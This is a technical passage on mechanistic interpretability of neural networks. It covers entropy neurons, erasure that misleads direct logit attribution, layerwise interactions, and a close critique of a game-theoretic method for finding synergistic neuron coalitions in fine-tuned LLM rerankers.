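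| Network: a × b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Averaged slopes: a/2 + b/2 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The averaged version is right when both neurons are on and when both are off, but it misses the interaction between them. Slopes taken from the particular input would miss it too, because they also describe a linear function. These slopes may also work less well than averaged ones for reading out concepts. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) tested them on Qwen, OLMo and LLaMA models and suggests that the details of each context add noise. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a compromise that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and computes a separate average for each.

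### Entropy neurons and the final normalisation

Direct logit attribution scores a single component by applying the unembedding to its output and dividing by S, the scale that the final normalisation used in the intact run. With S fixed, the contributions of all components add up to the model's logits, apart from constant terms. This additivity is convenient, but the method assumes that the component's output reaches the end of the network unchanged and that S would stay the same if the component were removed.

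The assumption about S does not hold for entropy neurons. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studied these neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small. They have large output weights but hardly affect any logit directly. Weight decay would probably have shrunk those weights if the neurons did nothing useful.

Stolfo and colleagues found the explanation in the unembedding matrix. It turns 768 stream coordinates into 50,257 logits, but about a dozen directions in the stream have almost no effect on any logit. Entropy neurons write almost entirely to these directions. Their output lengthens the stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and every logit shrinks towards the average. For example, if two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88 when only those two are counted. Doubling the divisor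 S reduces the logits to 2 and 1, and the probability to 0.73. The order of the tokens doesn't change, but the model becomes less confident.

To test this, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in the model's loss (its prediction error) over 25,600 tokens. They did this twice, once letting the normalisation scale change in response and once holding it at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. In some cases, holding the scale fixed removed most of the effect on the loss. They also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

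When GPT-2 small reads a passage twice, it predicts the second copy with high confidence, and one entropy neuron, 11.2378, becomes more active. Capping the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. Despite this effect, direct logit attribution would rank the neuron among the least important in its layer. On ordinary text, it slightly worsens predictions that are already right and makes confident errors less severe.

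A readout can avoid this error by recomputing the normalisation after each ablation, as the logit lens does. The score also has to measure confidence, because an entropy neuron will still look unimportant if the experimenter records only whether the top answer is correct.

Stolfo and colleagues also used the activation of neuron 11.2378 as a score, to find which earlier heads control it. They switched off the model's three main induction heads by making each attend only to the first token. Switching off L5H1 alone significantly reduced the neuron's activation. The other two heads made little difference alone, but switching them off reduced the activation further once L5H1 was also off. This is functional redundancy by the definition used here, and self-repair in layers after the neuron cannot have caused it.

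### Contributions that later layers erase

Direct logit attribution also assumes that a component's output survives to the end of the network, and this assumption can fail too. Elhage and colleagues suggested that some components clear space in the residual stream by removing what earlier ones wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers, numbered 0 to 3.

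They tracked how much of each component's output o remained in the stream vector h with the projection ratio,

PR = (h · o) / ‖o‖²,

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if nothing of it is left in that direction. For attention head L0H2, the ratio stayed close to 1 through layer 1, then fell to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads there wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of L0H2's output.

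Janiak and colleagues next tested whether these heads were responding to L0H2 or only happened to write in the opposite direction. They subtracted L0H2's output from the values that the six heads read and left it in the stream everywhere else. The ratio after layer 2 then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading L0H2's output.

Direct logit attribution credits both L0H2 and the heads that erase its output. When L0H2 appeared to favour one of the model's top two predictions, the erasing heads tended to favour the other (r = −0.70), and on average they cancelled about 61% of its apparent contribution. A logit lens applied after layer 0 or layer 1 would make a similar error, because L0H2's output is still in the residual stream then.

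Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which the attribution would mislead. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model completes with "bottom". According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 helps the model favour "bottom" over "top". But the attribution stayed the same when they fed the head unrelated text, so the head could not have been using the sentence about the cupboard. The same replacement drastically changed the attributions of the four other heads they tested.

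This test alone would not establish erasure, because a head that always wrote the same vector would pass it even if the vector survived to the output. The projection ratios are stronger evidence, but they come from one head in a small model. The anti-erasure neurons that Rushing and Nanda found in larger models behave similarly.

In larger models too, a component's output can be a poor guide to its role. Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights match words about truth or falsity, but in the intact model some had no effect on the verdict and others opposed it.

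### Interactions between input variables, layer by layer

A readout at every layer can also show where in a network an interaction first appears. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) does this for interactions between parts of the input, such as image patches or words in a sentence. It uses image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and two versions of the language model BERT that judge whether a film review is positive.

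At each layer they trained a linear probe to perform the network's own task. They then masked different subsets of the input variables, ran each masked input through the network up to that layer, and recorded the probe's score for the correct label,

v = log[p / (1 − p)],

where p is the probability that the probe gives that label. For two variables, their AND interaction is

I(i,j) = v(both) − v(only i) − v(only j) + v(neither),

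with every other variable masked. This has the same form as Δ, except that Δ leaves the other units intact. Larger sets follow the same alternating pattern.

Cheng and colleagues also defined an OR interaction, which is present if any variable in the set is present. An OR gate can be described either as a single OR interaction of +1 or as two individual effects of +1 and an AND interaction of −1. To choose between such descriptions, they split each score into an AND part and an OR part in whichever way gave the sparsest result. The labels AND and OR therefore depend partly on a preference for sparse descriptions. On average, about 22 interactions per MNIST image and 46 per CIFAR-10 image had a substantial effect on the network's output.

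They compared each layer's interactions with those at the output. If an interaction has the same sign at both, with a strength of 3 at the layer and 2 at the output, then 2 is shared and 1 is lost in later layers. If the strengths are instead 1 and 4, then 1 is shared and 3 is added in later layers. If the signs differ, nothing is shared.

In most of the networks, early and middle layers already contained most of the interactions that the output used, along with many that it didn't. The share of these surplus interactions rose with depth and then fell, so later layers mainly removed them. Interactions among many variables appeared later and often remained incomplete. They were also less stable when the experimenters added noise to the input, and networks trained separately on the same task shared fewer of them.

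"New" and "forgotten" describe what a linear probe can read from a layer, which may differ from what the layer contains. Cheng and colleagues note that early layers may represent many local patterns that the probe can't use. The probe can also create interactions. With two labels, v is a weighted sum of the layer's activations, so any interaction must come from the layers before the probe. With the ten labels of MNIST or CIFAR-10, v depends nonlinearly on the other nine labels, so variables with additive effects on the activations can still appear to interact.

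Interactions between inputs also differ from interactions between neurons. Masking an image patch changes every neuron that depends on it, and two patches can interact inside a single neuron. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, and 0 when either input is 0. The inputs have an interaction of +1, even though only one neuron is involved.

Suppose neuron A copies x₁, neuron B copies x₂, and a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(A + B − 1). A linear readout of A and B shows no interaction between the inputs. One layer later the interaction is +1, and it counts as new. Δ(A,B) at the output is also +1. The interaction between inputs at a layer reflects what the network has combined by that layer, whereas the interaction between neurons in that layer depends on how later layers use their outputs.

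### The cost of leaving out later layers

If the score is a weighted sum of the stream just after two neurons' layer, their Δ is 0, whether later layers would have ignored the loss of these neurons, compensated for it, or combined the two in an AND gate. Any interaction at such a readout must come from a nonlinear step in the readout itself, such as the final normalisation.

Leaving out the later layers' response is an advantage when measuring what a layer has already contributed to a prediction, because the measured drop then doesn't depend on whether a backup exists several layers later. But many neurons are useful only because of what later layers do with them. For example, a logit lens placed right after the heads that detect the repeated name in the two-name task would miss most of their value.

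L0H2 may be a similar case. Janiak and colleagues use "erasure" for cases where one component writes a signal, others read it, and another then removes it. According to direct logit attribution, L0H2 favours "bottom", which is the wrong answer. If the head is useful, it is probably because layer 1 uses its signal before layer 2 erases it, and neither an early readout nor direct logit attribution measures that use.

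## Pairwise synergy at a layer-local readout

Chowdhury and colleagues look for groups of neurons that work together in language models. They use an early readout, a score taken directly after one MLP layer, to estimate how strongly each pair of neurons in that layer interacts, and they use game theory to sort the neurons into coalitions. Their paper appeared at ICLR 2026 and revises a version from September 2025.

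### The layer-local logit

Chowdhury and colleagues study rerankers. After a search engine retrieves candidate passages for a query, a reranker reads the query with each passage and outputs a single relevance score. Their rerankers follow the recipe in *Fine-Tuning LLaMA for Multi-Stage Text Retrieval* (2023). The model processes the query and the passage as one text that ends with a special token, and a linear head turns the final vector h at that token into the score w·h + b, where w is a list of trained weights and b is a constant.

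Chowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, the fine-tuned matrix is

W + (α/r) A Bᵀ,

where A has m rows and r columns, B has n rows and r columns, and α is a scaling constant. With r = 8, LoRA trains about 147,000 numbers to correct the 59 million weights of one "up" matrix in LLaMA. The experimenters corrected only the MLP blocks in layers 7 to 14, where earlier work had found the most activity related to the task.

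Each neuron has its own row in the up and gate matrices, with matching rows in the corrections. Ablating neuron i here means restoring its original weights. This changes its activation from aᵢ to aᵢ⁰, the value those weights produce from the same incoming vector. The other neurons in the layer keep their activations because their weights and inputs stay the same.

The experimenters measure the effect with a layer-local logit,

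ℓ(x) = w·h′(x) + b,

where h′ is the residual stream vector just after the MLP block has added its output. They copy w and b from the trained head and use the same copies at every layer. This resembles a logit lens for a model with a single output, except that the formula has no normalisation.

The stated purpose is to find coalitions that are "intrinsically synergistic at the point they are formed". In an appendix that applies the method to a small digit classifier, Chowdhury and colleagues add that reading out early excludes the effects of deeper layers. However, w was fitted to the output of the last of 32 layers, so using it at layers 7 to 14 assumes that the same direction already represents relevance there.

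### Two scores for a pair of neurons

Pairwise ablation synergy, φ(i,j), is the interaction Δ(i,j) averaged over inputs, with the layer-local logit as the score. A layer of about 14,000 neurons has roughly 98 million pairs, so they estimate the score from second derivatives instead of ablating every pair:

φ(i,j) ≈ E[(∂²ℓ/∂aᵢ∂aⱼ) (aᵢ − aᵢ⁰)(aⱼ − aⱼ⁰)],

where E is the average over inputs. The second derivative measures how much the slope of the score with respect to one activation changes as the other activation changes.

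The other score, orthogonal co-activation, needs no ablation and no readout:

φ(i,j) = (1 − |cos(Wᵢ, Wⱼ)|) × ρ(aᵢ, aⱼ).

Wᵢ is the column of the down matrix that neuron i writes to the stream, and ρ is the correlation between the two neurons' activations. If the columns have a cosine similarity of 0.2 and the activations have a correlation of 0.5, the score is (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.4. The score is high for neurons that are active together but write in different directions. Chowdhury and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons capture complementary features.

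This score is a weak indicator of functional synergy. Two neurons can be active together and still have effects that add up, in which case their Δ is 0. Correlated activations can also indicate redundancy. The cosine may do little to distinguish these cases, because two unrelated directions in a stream with 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016. For most such pairs, the first factor would be close to 1 and the score would nearly equal the correlation.

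### From pair scores to coalitions

Chowdhury and colleagues turn pair scores into groups by treating the layer as a hedonic game, a game-theory model in which each player ranks the groups they could join by who else is in them. A partition puts every player in exactly one group. A group blocks the partition if all its members would be strictly better off in it than in their current groups. A partition that no group blocks is core stable.

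Here the players are neurons, and a neuron's utility in a group S comes from its three best partners there:

uᵢ(S) = (1/3) Σ φ(i,j), summed over the three partners j in S with the highest scores.

Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that neurons are not rational. They justify the analogy by comparing training to natural selection, arguing that training preserves whatever reduces the model's error and that many neurons reduce it only in combination with others.

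They then form coalitions with an algorithm called PAC Top-Cover:

1. Draw many random groups of 2 to 10 neurons.
2. For each neuron, find the drawn group in which its utility is highest, and draw an arrow from the neuron to each of its three best partners in that group.
3. Find a set of neurons that no arrow leaves and in which a path of arrows leads from every neuron to every other. This set is a coalition.
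4. Remove the coalition and repeat with the remaining neurons.

Suppose a layer has five neurons with these pair scores:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 6 | – | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 5 | – | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 4 | – | 0 |
| E | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | – |

The algorithm draws the groups {A,B,C,D}, {A,B,E} and {C,D,E}. A has a utility of (6 + 5 + 4)/3 = 5 in {A,B,C,D} and (6 + 1)/3 = 2.33 in {A,B,E}, so its arrows go to B, C and D. The utilities of B, C and D are also highest in {A,B,C,D}, so their arrows stay within that group. E's utility is highest in {A,B,E}, so its arrows go to A and B. No arrow leaves {A,B,C,D}, so it becomes the first coalition, leaving E alone. This partition is core stable because A, B, C and D each have their three best partners.

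The result depends on which groups the algorithm draws. If it drew only {A,B,E} and {C,D,E}, the first coalition would be {A,B,E}, and C and D would stay separate unless a later draw contained just the two of them. The group {A,B,C,D} would block this partition, since all four neurons would have a higher utility in it, but the algorithm never drew that group.

The paper also defines utility in two ways. The main text divides by three even when a group has fewer than three possible partners, while the algorithm's pseudocode divides by the number of possible partners. In the pair {A,B}, A's utility is 2 by the main text and 6 by the pseudocode. In {A,B,C,D}, A's utility is 5, so the pair ranks below this group by the main text but above it by the pseudocode. The definitions differ only for pairs and triples, but these are two of the nine group sizes the algorithm draws.

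The algorithm draws arrows from a neuron to its best available partners even if all of the neuron's pair scores are negative, so belonging to a coalition is not in itself evidence of synergy.

### Why a linear readout gives no interaction

The layer-local logit raises a more basic problem. An MLP block adds up the outputs of its neurons, so the stream vector after the block is

h′ = m + Σ aₖdₖ,

where m is the rest of the stream and dₖ is neuron k's column of the down matrix. Substituting this into the readout gives

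ℓ = w·m + b + Σ aₖ(w·dₖ).

Each neuron has its own term in the sum. Ablating neuron i changes only aᵢ, so the drop is

D(i) = (aᵢ − aᵢ⁰)(w·dᵢ).

Ablating i and j together changes two separate terms, so D(i,j) = D(i) + D(j), and therefore

Δ(i,j) = D(i) + D(j) − D(i,j) = 0.

For example, if ablation lowers aᵢ from 1.5 to 1.2 and w·dᵢ is 0.4, then D(i) is 0.12. If it lowers aⱼ from 1.0 to 0.8 and w·dⱼ is 0.5, then D(j) is 0.10. Ablating both lowers the score by 0.22.

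The interaction is zero for every pair and every input, whatever value replaces the activations. Interactions among three or more neurons are also zero. The nonlinear steps in the MLP block don't change this, because they act on each neuron separately, multiplying its gate value by its up value. If fine-tuning also changed the down matrix, restoring a neuron's column would still alter only that neuron's term. Other tokens don't change the result either, because there is no attention step between the ablated neurons and the readout.

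The second-derivative estimate is zero as well. The slope of ℓ with respect to aᵢ is w·dᵢ, which doesn't depend on aⱼ.

If all the pair scores are zero, every group in the hedonic game gives every neuron the same utility, so no group blocks any partition and every partition is core stable. The algorithm would still return coalitions, but its tie-breaking rules and the groups it happened to draw would determine them.

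A linear readout placed directly after the layer excludes self-repair, but it also excludes every nonlinear step that could make two of the layer's neurons interact, so their interaction should be zero. Yet Chowdhury and colleagues report average interactions clearly above zero for their coalitions. Their calculation must therefore differ from the written definition.

### Where the non-zero values could come from

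The table lists three possible sources and, for each, a change that would make Δ zero again if that source were responsible.

| Possible source | How it creates an interaction | Change that would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation in the copied head | Removing one neuron's output rescales everything else in the stream | Keep the scale from the intact run |
| Ablation in several layers at once | A change in an earlier layer alters the inputs of later neurons | Restore weights in one layer only |
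| A nonlinear score | Additive changes in w·h′ + b have non-additive effects on the score | Use w·h′ + b itself |

The paper does not specify any of these. It includes a link to the code, which would show what the experimenters computed.

All three language models normalise the stream before the final head, so a copy of the head could easily include this step. The digit classifier in the appendix also normalises its last hidden vector before a linear layer. Chowdhury and colleagues write that they cloned its "final classifier head" and applied it directly to the hidden layers, but this wording does not make clear whether the head includes the normalisation.

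Ablation in several layers fits the preprint's wording better than the published version's. Chowdhury and colleagues say in the preprint that they set activations to zero "inside the LoRA-adapted MLPs", which could mean that they ablated the neuron with the same index in all eight adapted layers. Attention and later MLP blocks would then lie between some of the ablated neurons and the readout, and either can create interactions.

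*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen et al., 2025) gives an example of how attention does this. A head attends to three tokens with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Ablating the attention score of either of the first two tokens shifts all the weight to the other, so the output stays at 1. Ablating both shifts the weight to the third token, and the output falls to 0. This gives Δ = −1, as in an OR gate.

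Ablation in several layers can't be the whole explanation, however. Layer 7 is the first adapted layer, so no earlier ablation could affect it, and its interactions would still be zero. But Chowdhury and colleagues report that their coalitions had significantly higher synergy than the best alternative grouping in every layer, which would be impossible in layer 7 if all its interactions were zero.

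The experimenters may also have used a nonlinear score. "Logit" normally means a score before any squashing function, but the appendix describes the reranker's output as a number between 0 and 1, and a linear head's output isn't limited to that range. If they applied a squashing function, neurons with additive effects on the logit could look synergistic or redundant. Scoring the model by its squared error would have a similar effect. If y is the correct value and the score is −(ℓ − y)², the interaction is exactly −2 × D(i) × D(j), where D(i) and D(j) are the drops in ℓ. Two neurons would then look redundant if they push ℓ in the same direction and synergistic if they push it in opposite directions.

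### What normalisation does to a pair of neurons

Normalisation can make two neurons interact even if they write to different coordinates, because its scale depends on the whole stream vector. Suppose the stream vector is (2, 2, 1), and one neuron writes the first coordinate while another writes the second. Normalisation divides the vector by its length, which is 3 before any ablation. Ablating a neuron sets its coordinate to 0. The table shows two linear readouts of the scaled vector.

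| Stream | Length | Third coordinate | Sum of first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both neurons: (2, 2, 1) | 3 | 0.333 | 1.333 |
| Without the first: (0, 2, 1) | 2.236 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| Without the second: (2, 0, 1) | 2.236 | 0.447 | 0.894 |
| Without both: (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Δ | | +0.44 | −0.46 |

Reading the third coordinate gives

Δ = 0.333 − 0.447 − 0.447 + 1 = +0.44,

although neither neuron writes to that coordinate. They affect it only by making the vector longer. Reading the sum of the first two coordinates gives −0.46, so the same two neurons look synergistic through one readout and redundant through the other. In both cases the interaction comes entirely from the division by length.

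In this example, the second-derivative estimate is +0.20 for both readouts, which is too small for the third coordinate and has the wrong sign for the sum of the first two. The estimate is reliable only for small changes. If ablation lowers each activation from 2 to 1.9 instead of to 0, the exact interaction is about +0.0005 for both readouts, and the estimate agrees. The sign of the true interaction for the sum therefore depends on how far the ablation moves the activations. Restoring the weights from before fine-tuning probably changes activations less than setting them to zero, so it matters which method the experimenters used.

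Removing the variable scale removes the interaction. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) replaced the divisor in each normalisation step of GPT-2 with a constant. They changed one step at a time, fine-tuning the model between changes, because changing all the steps at once broke it. They compared direct logit attribution, which assumes a fixed scale, with the exact direct effect of each attention head. In the original GPT-2 small, the two differed on average by 49% of the size of the exact effect. In the model without normalisation, they were identical. A layer-local logit in such a model would be linear even if the readout copied the whole output head, so Δ would be zero for every pair of neurons in the layer just before the readout.

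Normalisation would explain why the interactions are not exactly zero, but it may not explain their size. A layer has thousands of neurons, and each usually contributes little to the length of the stream. If restoring one neuron moves the stream by 0.1% of its length, the interaction that normalisation creates between two such neurons is at most about six millionths of the largest score the readout can give. Chowdhury and colleagues report averages of around 0.1. For normalisation to produce averages that large, the neurons would have to move the stream much further, or the readout's scores would have to range into the tens of thousands.

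### The sign of the score in the two versions

The preprint and the published paper define the ablation score with opposite signs.

| | September 2025 preprint | ICLR 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation score used to form coalitions | −Δ | Δ |
| Synergy metric used to evaluate them | Δ | Δ |
| Ablation used in the metric | Set activations to zero | Restore weights from before fine-tuning |
| Changes in activation used in the estimate | Whole activations | Differences caused by fine-tuning |

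Under the preprint's formulas, the algorithm would favour pairs with a negative Δ, so its coalitions should score badly in the evaluation, yet the preprint reports that they scored best. The published paper removes the minus sign and changes the description of the ablation, but its table of synergy results is the same. The revisions therefore probably corrected only the description of the calculation, although this can't be confirmed from the papers alone.

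The published formula has the same sign as Δ, but the explanation beside it still doesn't match. In both versions, Chowdhury and colleagues write that a positive value of the metric means that removing both neurons has more effect than the two separate removals combined. For signed drops, a positive value means that removing both has less effect, as the AND gate showed. In the preprint, the explanation did fit the score used to form coalitions, which was −Δ. Removing the minus sign made the two formulas consistent, but neither matches the explanation.

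The explanation can hold for neurons that lower the score. If removing either of two neurons raises the score by 1 and removing both raises it by 3, the drops are −1, −1 and −3, and Δ is −1 − 1 + 3 = +1. Here a positive Δ does mean that the joint change is larger in size than the separate changes combined. The readout of the third coordinate in the normalisation example is one such case. But for neurons that raise the score, a reader who relies on the explanation will mistake synergy for redundancy.

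### What the stability guarantee covers

The "PAC" in PAC Top-Cover stands for "probably approximately correct", a learning-theory standard for conclusions drawn from random samples. Sliwinski and Zick (2017), in *Learning Hedonic Games*, applied it to hedonic games in which nobody knows the players' preferences in advance. An algorithm receives a sample of groups, along with how much each member values its group, and proposes a partition of the players. The partition is ε-PAC stable if a new group drawn from the same distribution has a probability of less than ε of blocking it. The algorithm must produce such a partition with probability at least 1 − δ.

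Sliwinski and Zick prove that such a guarantee is possible for top-responsive games, where a player judges a group by its best partners in it, as long as the reported values reveal which best partners a player ranks higher. It is impossible in general for additively separable games, where a player adds up the values of all the other members. Their counterexample has five players in a ring, and the samples contain only pairs of neighbours. Whether a stable partition exists depends on how the players value those they never appear with, which can't be learned from the samples. The preprint describes the neurons' utilities as additively separable, while the published version calls them top-responsive, which better fits a utility based on three partners.

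The guarantee also requires enough samples. The preprint gives the number per round as being of the order of

(n²/ε) × log(n/δ),

where n is the number of neurons. The experimenters set ε and δ to 0.1. For 14,000 neurons, and ignoring any constant factor, this comes to about 23 billion groups per round. They drew 800,000, or about 29,000 times fewer. The original theorem is more demanding still. It requires batches of about 124 billion groups and a total of around 2.4 × 10¹⁹. By the preprint's formula, 800,000 groups would be enough for a layer of about 107 neurons. The published version replaces the formula with a general statement that the number of samples must be polynomial in n, 1/ε and log(1/δ).

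With so few samples, the algorithm rarely groups a neuron with its best partners. If it draws groups of 2 to 10 neurons uniformly at random, as the main text describes, an average neuron appears in about 340 of the 800,000 groups and shares at least one with about 14% of the other neurons. Its chance of ever appearing in a group with all three of its best partners is about 1 in 40 million. The experimenters also kept only the 80,000 groups with the highest utility. This favours better partners, but the remaining groups are no longer the independent random sample that the theorem assumes.

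Even with enough samples, the guarantee would be weak, because it covers only groups like those the algorithm draws. A random group blocks a partition only if every member would be better off in that group, which is unlikely for larger groups. Suppose each neuron independently has a 50% chance of being better off in a random group than in its assigned coalition. A random pair then blocks the partition with probability 1/4, and a random group of ten with probability 1/1,024. The average over the nine group sizes is about 5.5%. The partition would therefore meet the standard of ε = 0.1, even though the typical neuron is no better off in its coalition than in a random group.

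It is also unclear why the method needs sampling. Sliwinski and Zick sample because the preferences in their setting are unknown. Here, the algorithm takes the complete table of pair scores as input, and the neurons' utilities follow directly from those scores. For 14,000 neurons, the table has 196 million entries, and a computer can find every neuron's three best partners within seconds. The original Top Covering algorithm, which Sliwinski and Zick adapted, could then find a partition that no group of neurons blocks, whatever the group's size. Sampling would save computation only if the experimenters scored only the pairs they sampled.

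Even an exactly stable partition would show only that the grouping fits the pair scores. The Top Covering algorithm would also find one for a table of random numbers, so the evidence for synergy depends on what the pair scores measure.

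## What the neuron-coalition experiments found

As written, the formula for pairwise ablation synergy gives zero for every pair of neurons, so the case for neuron coalitions depends on how the groups behave in experiments. Chowdhury and colleagues grouped the neurons separately in each fine-tuned layer, from 7 to 14, and tested their LLaMA, Mistral and Pythia models on three tasks: ranking passages by relevance to a query, computing the share of query words that appear in a passage, and computing how often those words appear relative to the passage's length. They trained the models on MS MARCO, a collection of real web searches, and tested them on data from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning tracks, which they treat as out of distribution.

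The experiments compared five ways of forming groups of neurons. Two used the hedonic game, one with ablation synergy as the pair score and the other with orthogonal co-activation. Two were standard clustering methods, k-means and hierarchical clustering, which group neurons with similar activations. The fifth drew random groups with matched sizes. The table gives the lowest and highest results across models and tasks, except in the last column, which averages over the models.

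| Grouping | Pairwise synergy | Synergy ratio | Drop when ablated | Alignment R² | Predictive R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.02 to 0.03 | 0.41 to 0.53 | 0.00 to 0.02 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.08 to 0.12 |
| K-means | −0.23 to −0.13 | 0.31 to 0.38 | 0.02 to 0.04 | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.21 |
| Hierarchical | −0.17 to −0.08 | 0.39 to 0.44 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0.17 to 0.21 |
| Hedonic, co-activation | 0.01 to 0.10 | 0.71 to 0.78 | 0.06 to 0.10 | 0.38 to 0.49 | 0.33 to 0.38 |
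| Hedonic, ablation synergy | 0.09 to 0.16 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.10 to 0.17 | 0.55 to 0.67 | 0.42 to 0.47 |

### The synergy scores

Pairwise synergy is the average Δ over all pairs in a group. In all nine combinations of model and task, random groups are the strongest baseline on this measure and k-means is the weakest. Chowdhury and colleagues' coalitions beat the random groups by 0.07 to 0.16. They report an average margin of 0.29 over k-means, which their conclusion wrongly describes as the margin over the strongest baseline. K-means probably does badly because neurons with similar activations tend to be redundant.

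The comparison also favors the coalitions built from ablation synergy, because the algorithm selects pairs with a high Δ and the evaluation then averages Δ. Even if every true interaction were zero, picking the pairs with the highest noisy estimates and scoring them on the same estimates would give a positive average. The co-activation coalitions are a fairer test, since the algorithm that forms them never uses Δ, but their scores are less impressive. In six of the nine combinations, their confidence interval overlaps or touches that of the random groups, and in one their average is slightly lower.

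The synergy ratio divides the sum of Δ over all ordered pairs in a group by the sum of the single drops. For one group this is the same as

ratio = (group size − 1) × average Δ / average single drop.

The ratio rises with group size if the other two averages stay the same, although Chowdhury and colleagues call it size-agnostic. K-means and hierarchical clustering produced groups of 20 to 45 neurons, while the hedonic game produced one coalition of more than 150 neurons in each layer, about 100 pairs, and several hundred groups of sizes in between.

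The formula also shows a conflict in the results. It implies that the average single drop is negative for the k-means groups, which have a negative average Δ and a positive ratio, but positive for the hedonic coalitions, where both are positive. The two methods divide up essentially the same neurons, so their average single drops should be about the same. Averages over many groups don't have to follow the formula exactly, and a few groups whose single drops nearly cancel could distort the ratio. But the confidence intervals are narrow, and Chowdhury and colleagues do not discuss the mismatch.

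The preprint by Chowdhury and colleagues also reports the same scores but gives different formulas, so readers cannot tell from the scores which written procedure produced them.

Averaging Δ loses information even when each Δ is correct. A group with one pair at +1 and another at −1 has the same average as a group with no interactions, so the near-zero scores of the random groups could hide strong interactions of both signs. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) prove that common pair scores also fail when three inputs work together. In their example, the output depends on whether an odd number of the three inputs are on. Replacing any of the inputs with random values makes the output wrong half the time. Any two inputs therefore have a Δ of +½ if the third is intact and 0 if it is not. Some standard scores average these to ¼, while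 others give the pair 0 because the effect needs all three inputs. Aghilar and colleagues instead report the strongest synergy and the strongest redundancy found for each pair in any context.

### What a coalition's removal costs

Chowdhury and colleagues ablated a whole coalition and measured how much the model's performance fell. For relevance they used NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant passages rank near the top. For the other two tasks they used mean squared error. The drop was 0.10 to 0.17 for coalitions built from ablation synergy and 0.02 to 0.04 for the clusters, so removing the coalitions did about three to five times as much damage.

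It is unclear where in the network the paper measures this drop. Its formula uses the symbol for the layer-local logit, which a footnote defines as a score taken directly after the layer. Taken literally, this means the drop is measured at the hidden layer. But the paper also calls it a "performance drop" and concludes that the coalitions are "functionally indispensable", which would require a drop at the model's output. A drop at the hidden layer would show only that the neurons write in a direction the copied head responds to, since later layers might not use what they wrote, or might replace it.

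The relevance drops are also surprisingly large. Fine-tuning raised NDCG@10 from 0.18 to about 0.75, so a drop of 0.14 to 0.17 cancels 25% to 30% of the gain. Each layer has around 500 coalitions of two or more neurons, so an average one seems unlikely to affect the output this much. The figure would be easier to explain if it covered only the most important coalitions, or if each ablation affected several layers.

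For the two statistical tasks, a similar drop in performance can be large for one model and negligible for another. The share of query words in a passage lies between 0 and 1, so always guessing 0.5 gives a squared error of at most 0.25. After fine-tuning, the error was 0.05 for Pythia, 0.52 for LLaMA and 10.94 for Mistral. An increase of 0.14 would nearly quadruple Pythia's error, while an increase of 0.13 would change Mistral's by about 1%. These errors come from models trained for 0.3 epochs, but the main text gives three epochs, so the models used in the ablations may have been better. If they weren't, LLaMA and Mistral had not learned the task whose neurons the experiment was meant to explain.

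### Alignment with retrieval features

Chowdhury and colleagues next compared each coalition's mean activation with a list of standard search-engine features, such as word counts and measures of how rare a query word is. The squared correlation with the best-matching feature was 0.55 to 0.67 for the coalitions built from ablation synergy and at most 0.18 for the clusters. This is the clearest gap in the language-model results, and the algorithm did not optimise for it directly. However, the list includes the two statistics that the models learned to output in the other two tasks, so a coalition in one of those models could score well by tracking the training target.

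They also used the mean activations of all the coalitions as inputs to a ridge regression, a linear model that penalizes large weights. It predicted the test targets with an R² of 0.42 to 0.47, about twice that of the clusters or more. This shows that the coalitions' mean activations preserve useful information, but not that their neurons are synergistic. If two neurons encode a label through XOR, their mean activation is ½ when the label is 1, and either 0 or 1 when the label is 0. The mean has no correlation with the label, so the regression would do poorly on a perfectly synergistic pair but well on a group of neurons that all carry the same noisy signal.

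The results show that hedonic coalitions make better groups than clusters do. But neither test includes single neurons as a baseline, so a coalition's best neuron might align with a retrieval feature just as well as the whole coalition does.

### Coalitions from layer to layer

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried to follow coalitions through the network. They estimated how strongly each coalition influences each coalition in the next layer, using the size of the weights between them and typical activations, and then matched the coalitions in pairs. For each pair, they calculated the share of the first coalition's output that goes to the second and the share of the second's input that comes from the first. The coalition persists if both shares are high, vanishes if both are low, splits if only the input share is high, and merges with others if only the output share is high.

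At each step, 47% to 78% of coalitions vanished, 17% to 51% split, 1% to 12% persisted, and at most 0.5% merged. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that MLP layers mainly filter and refine features instead of combining them, although they describe the analysis as exploratory.

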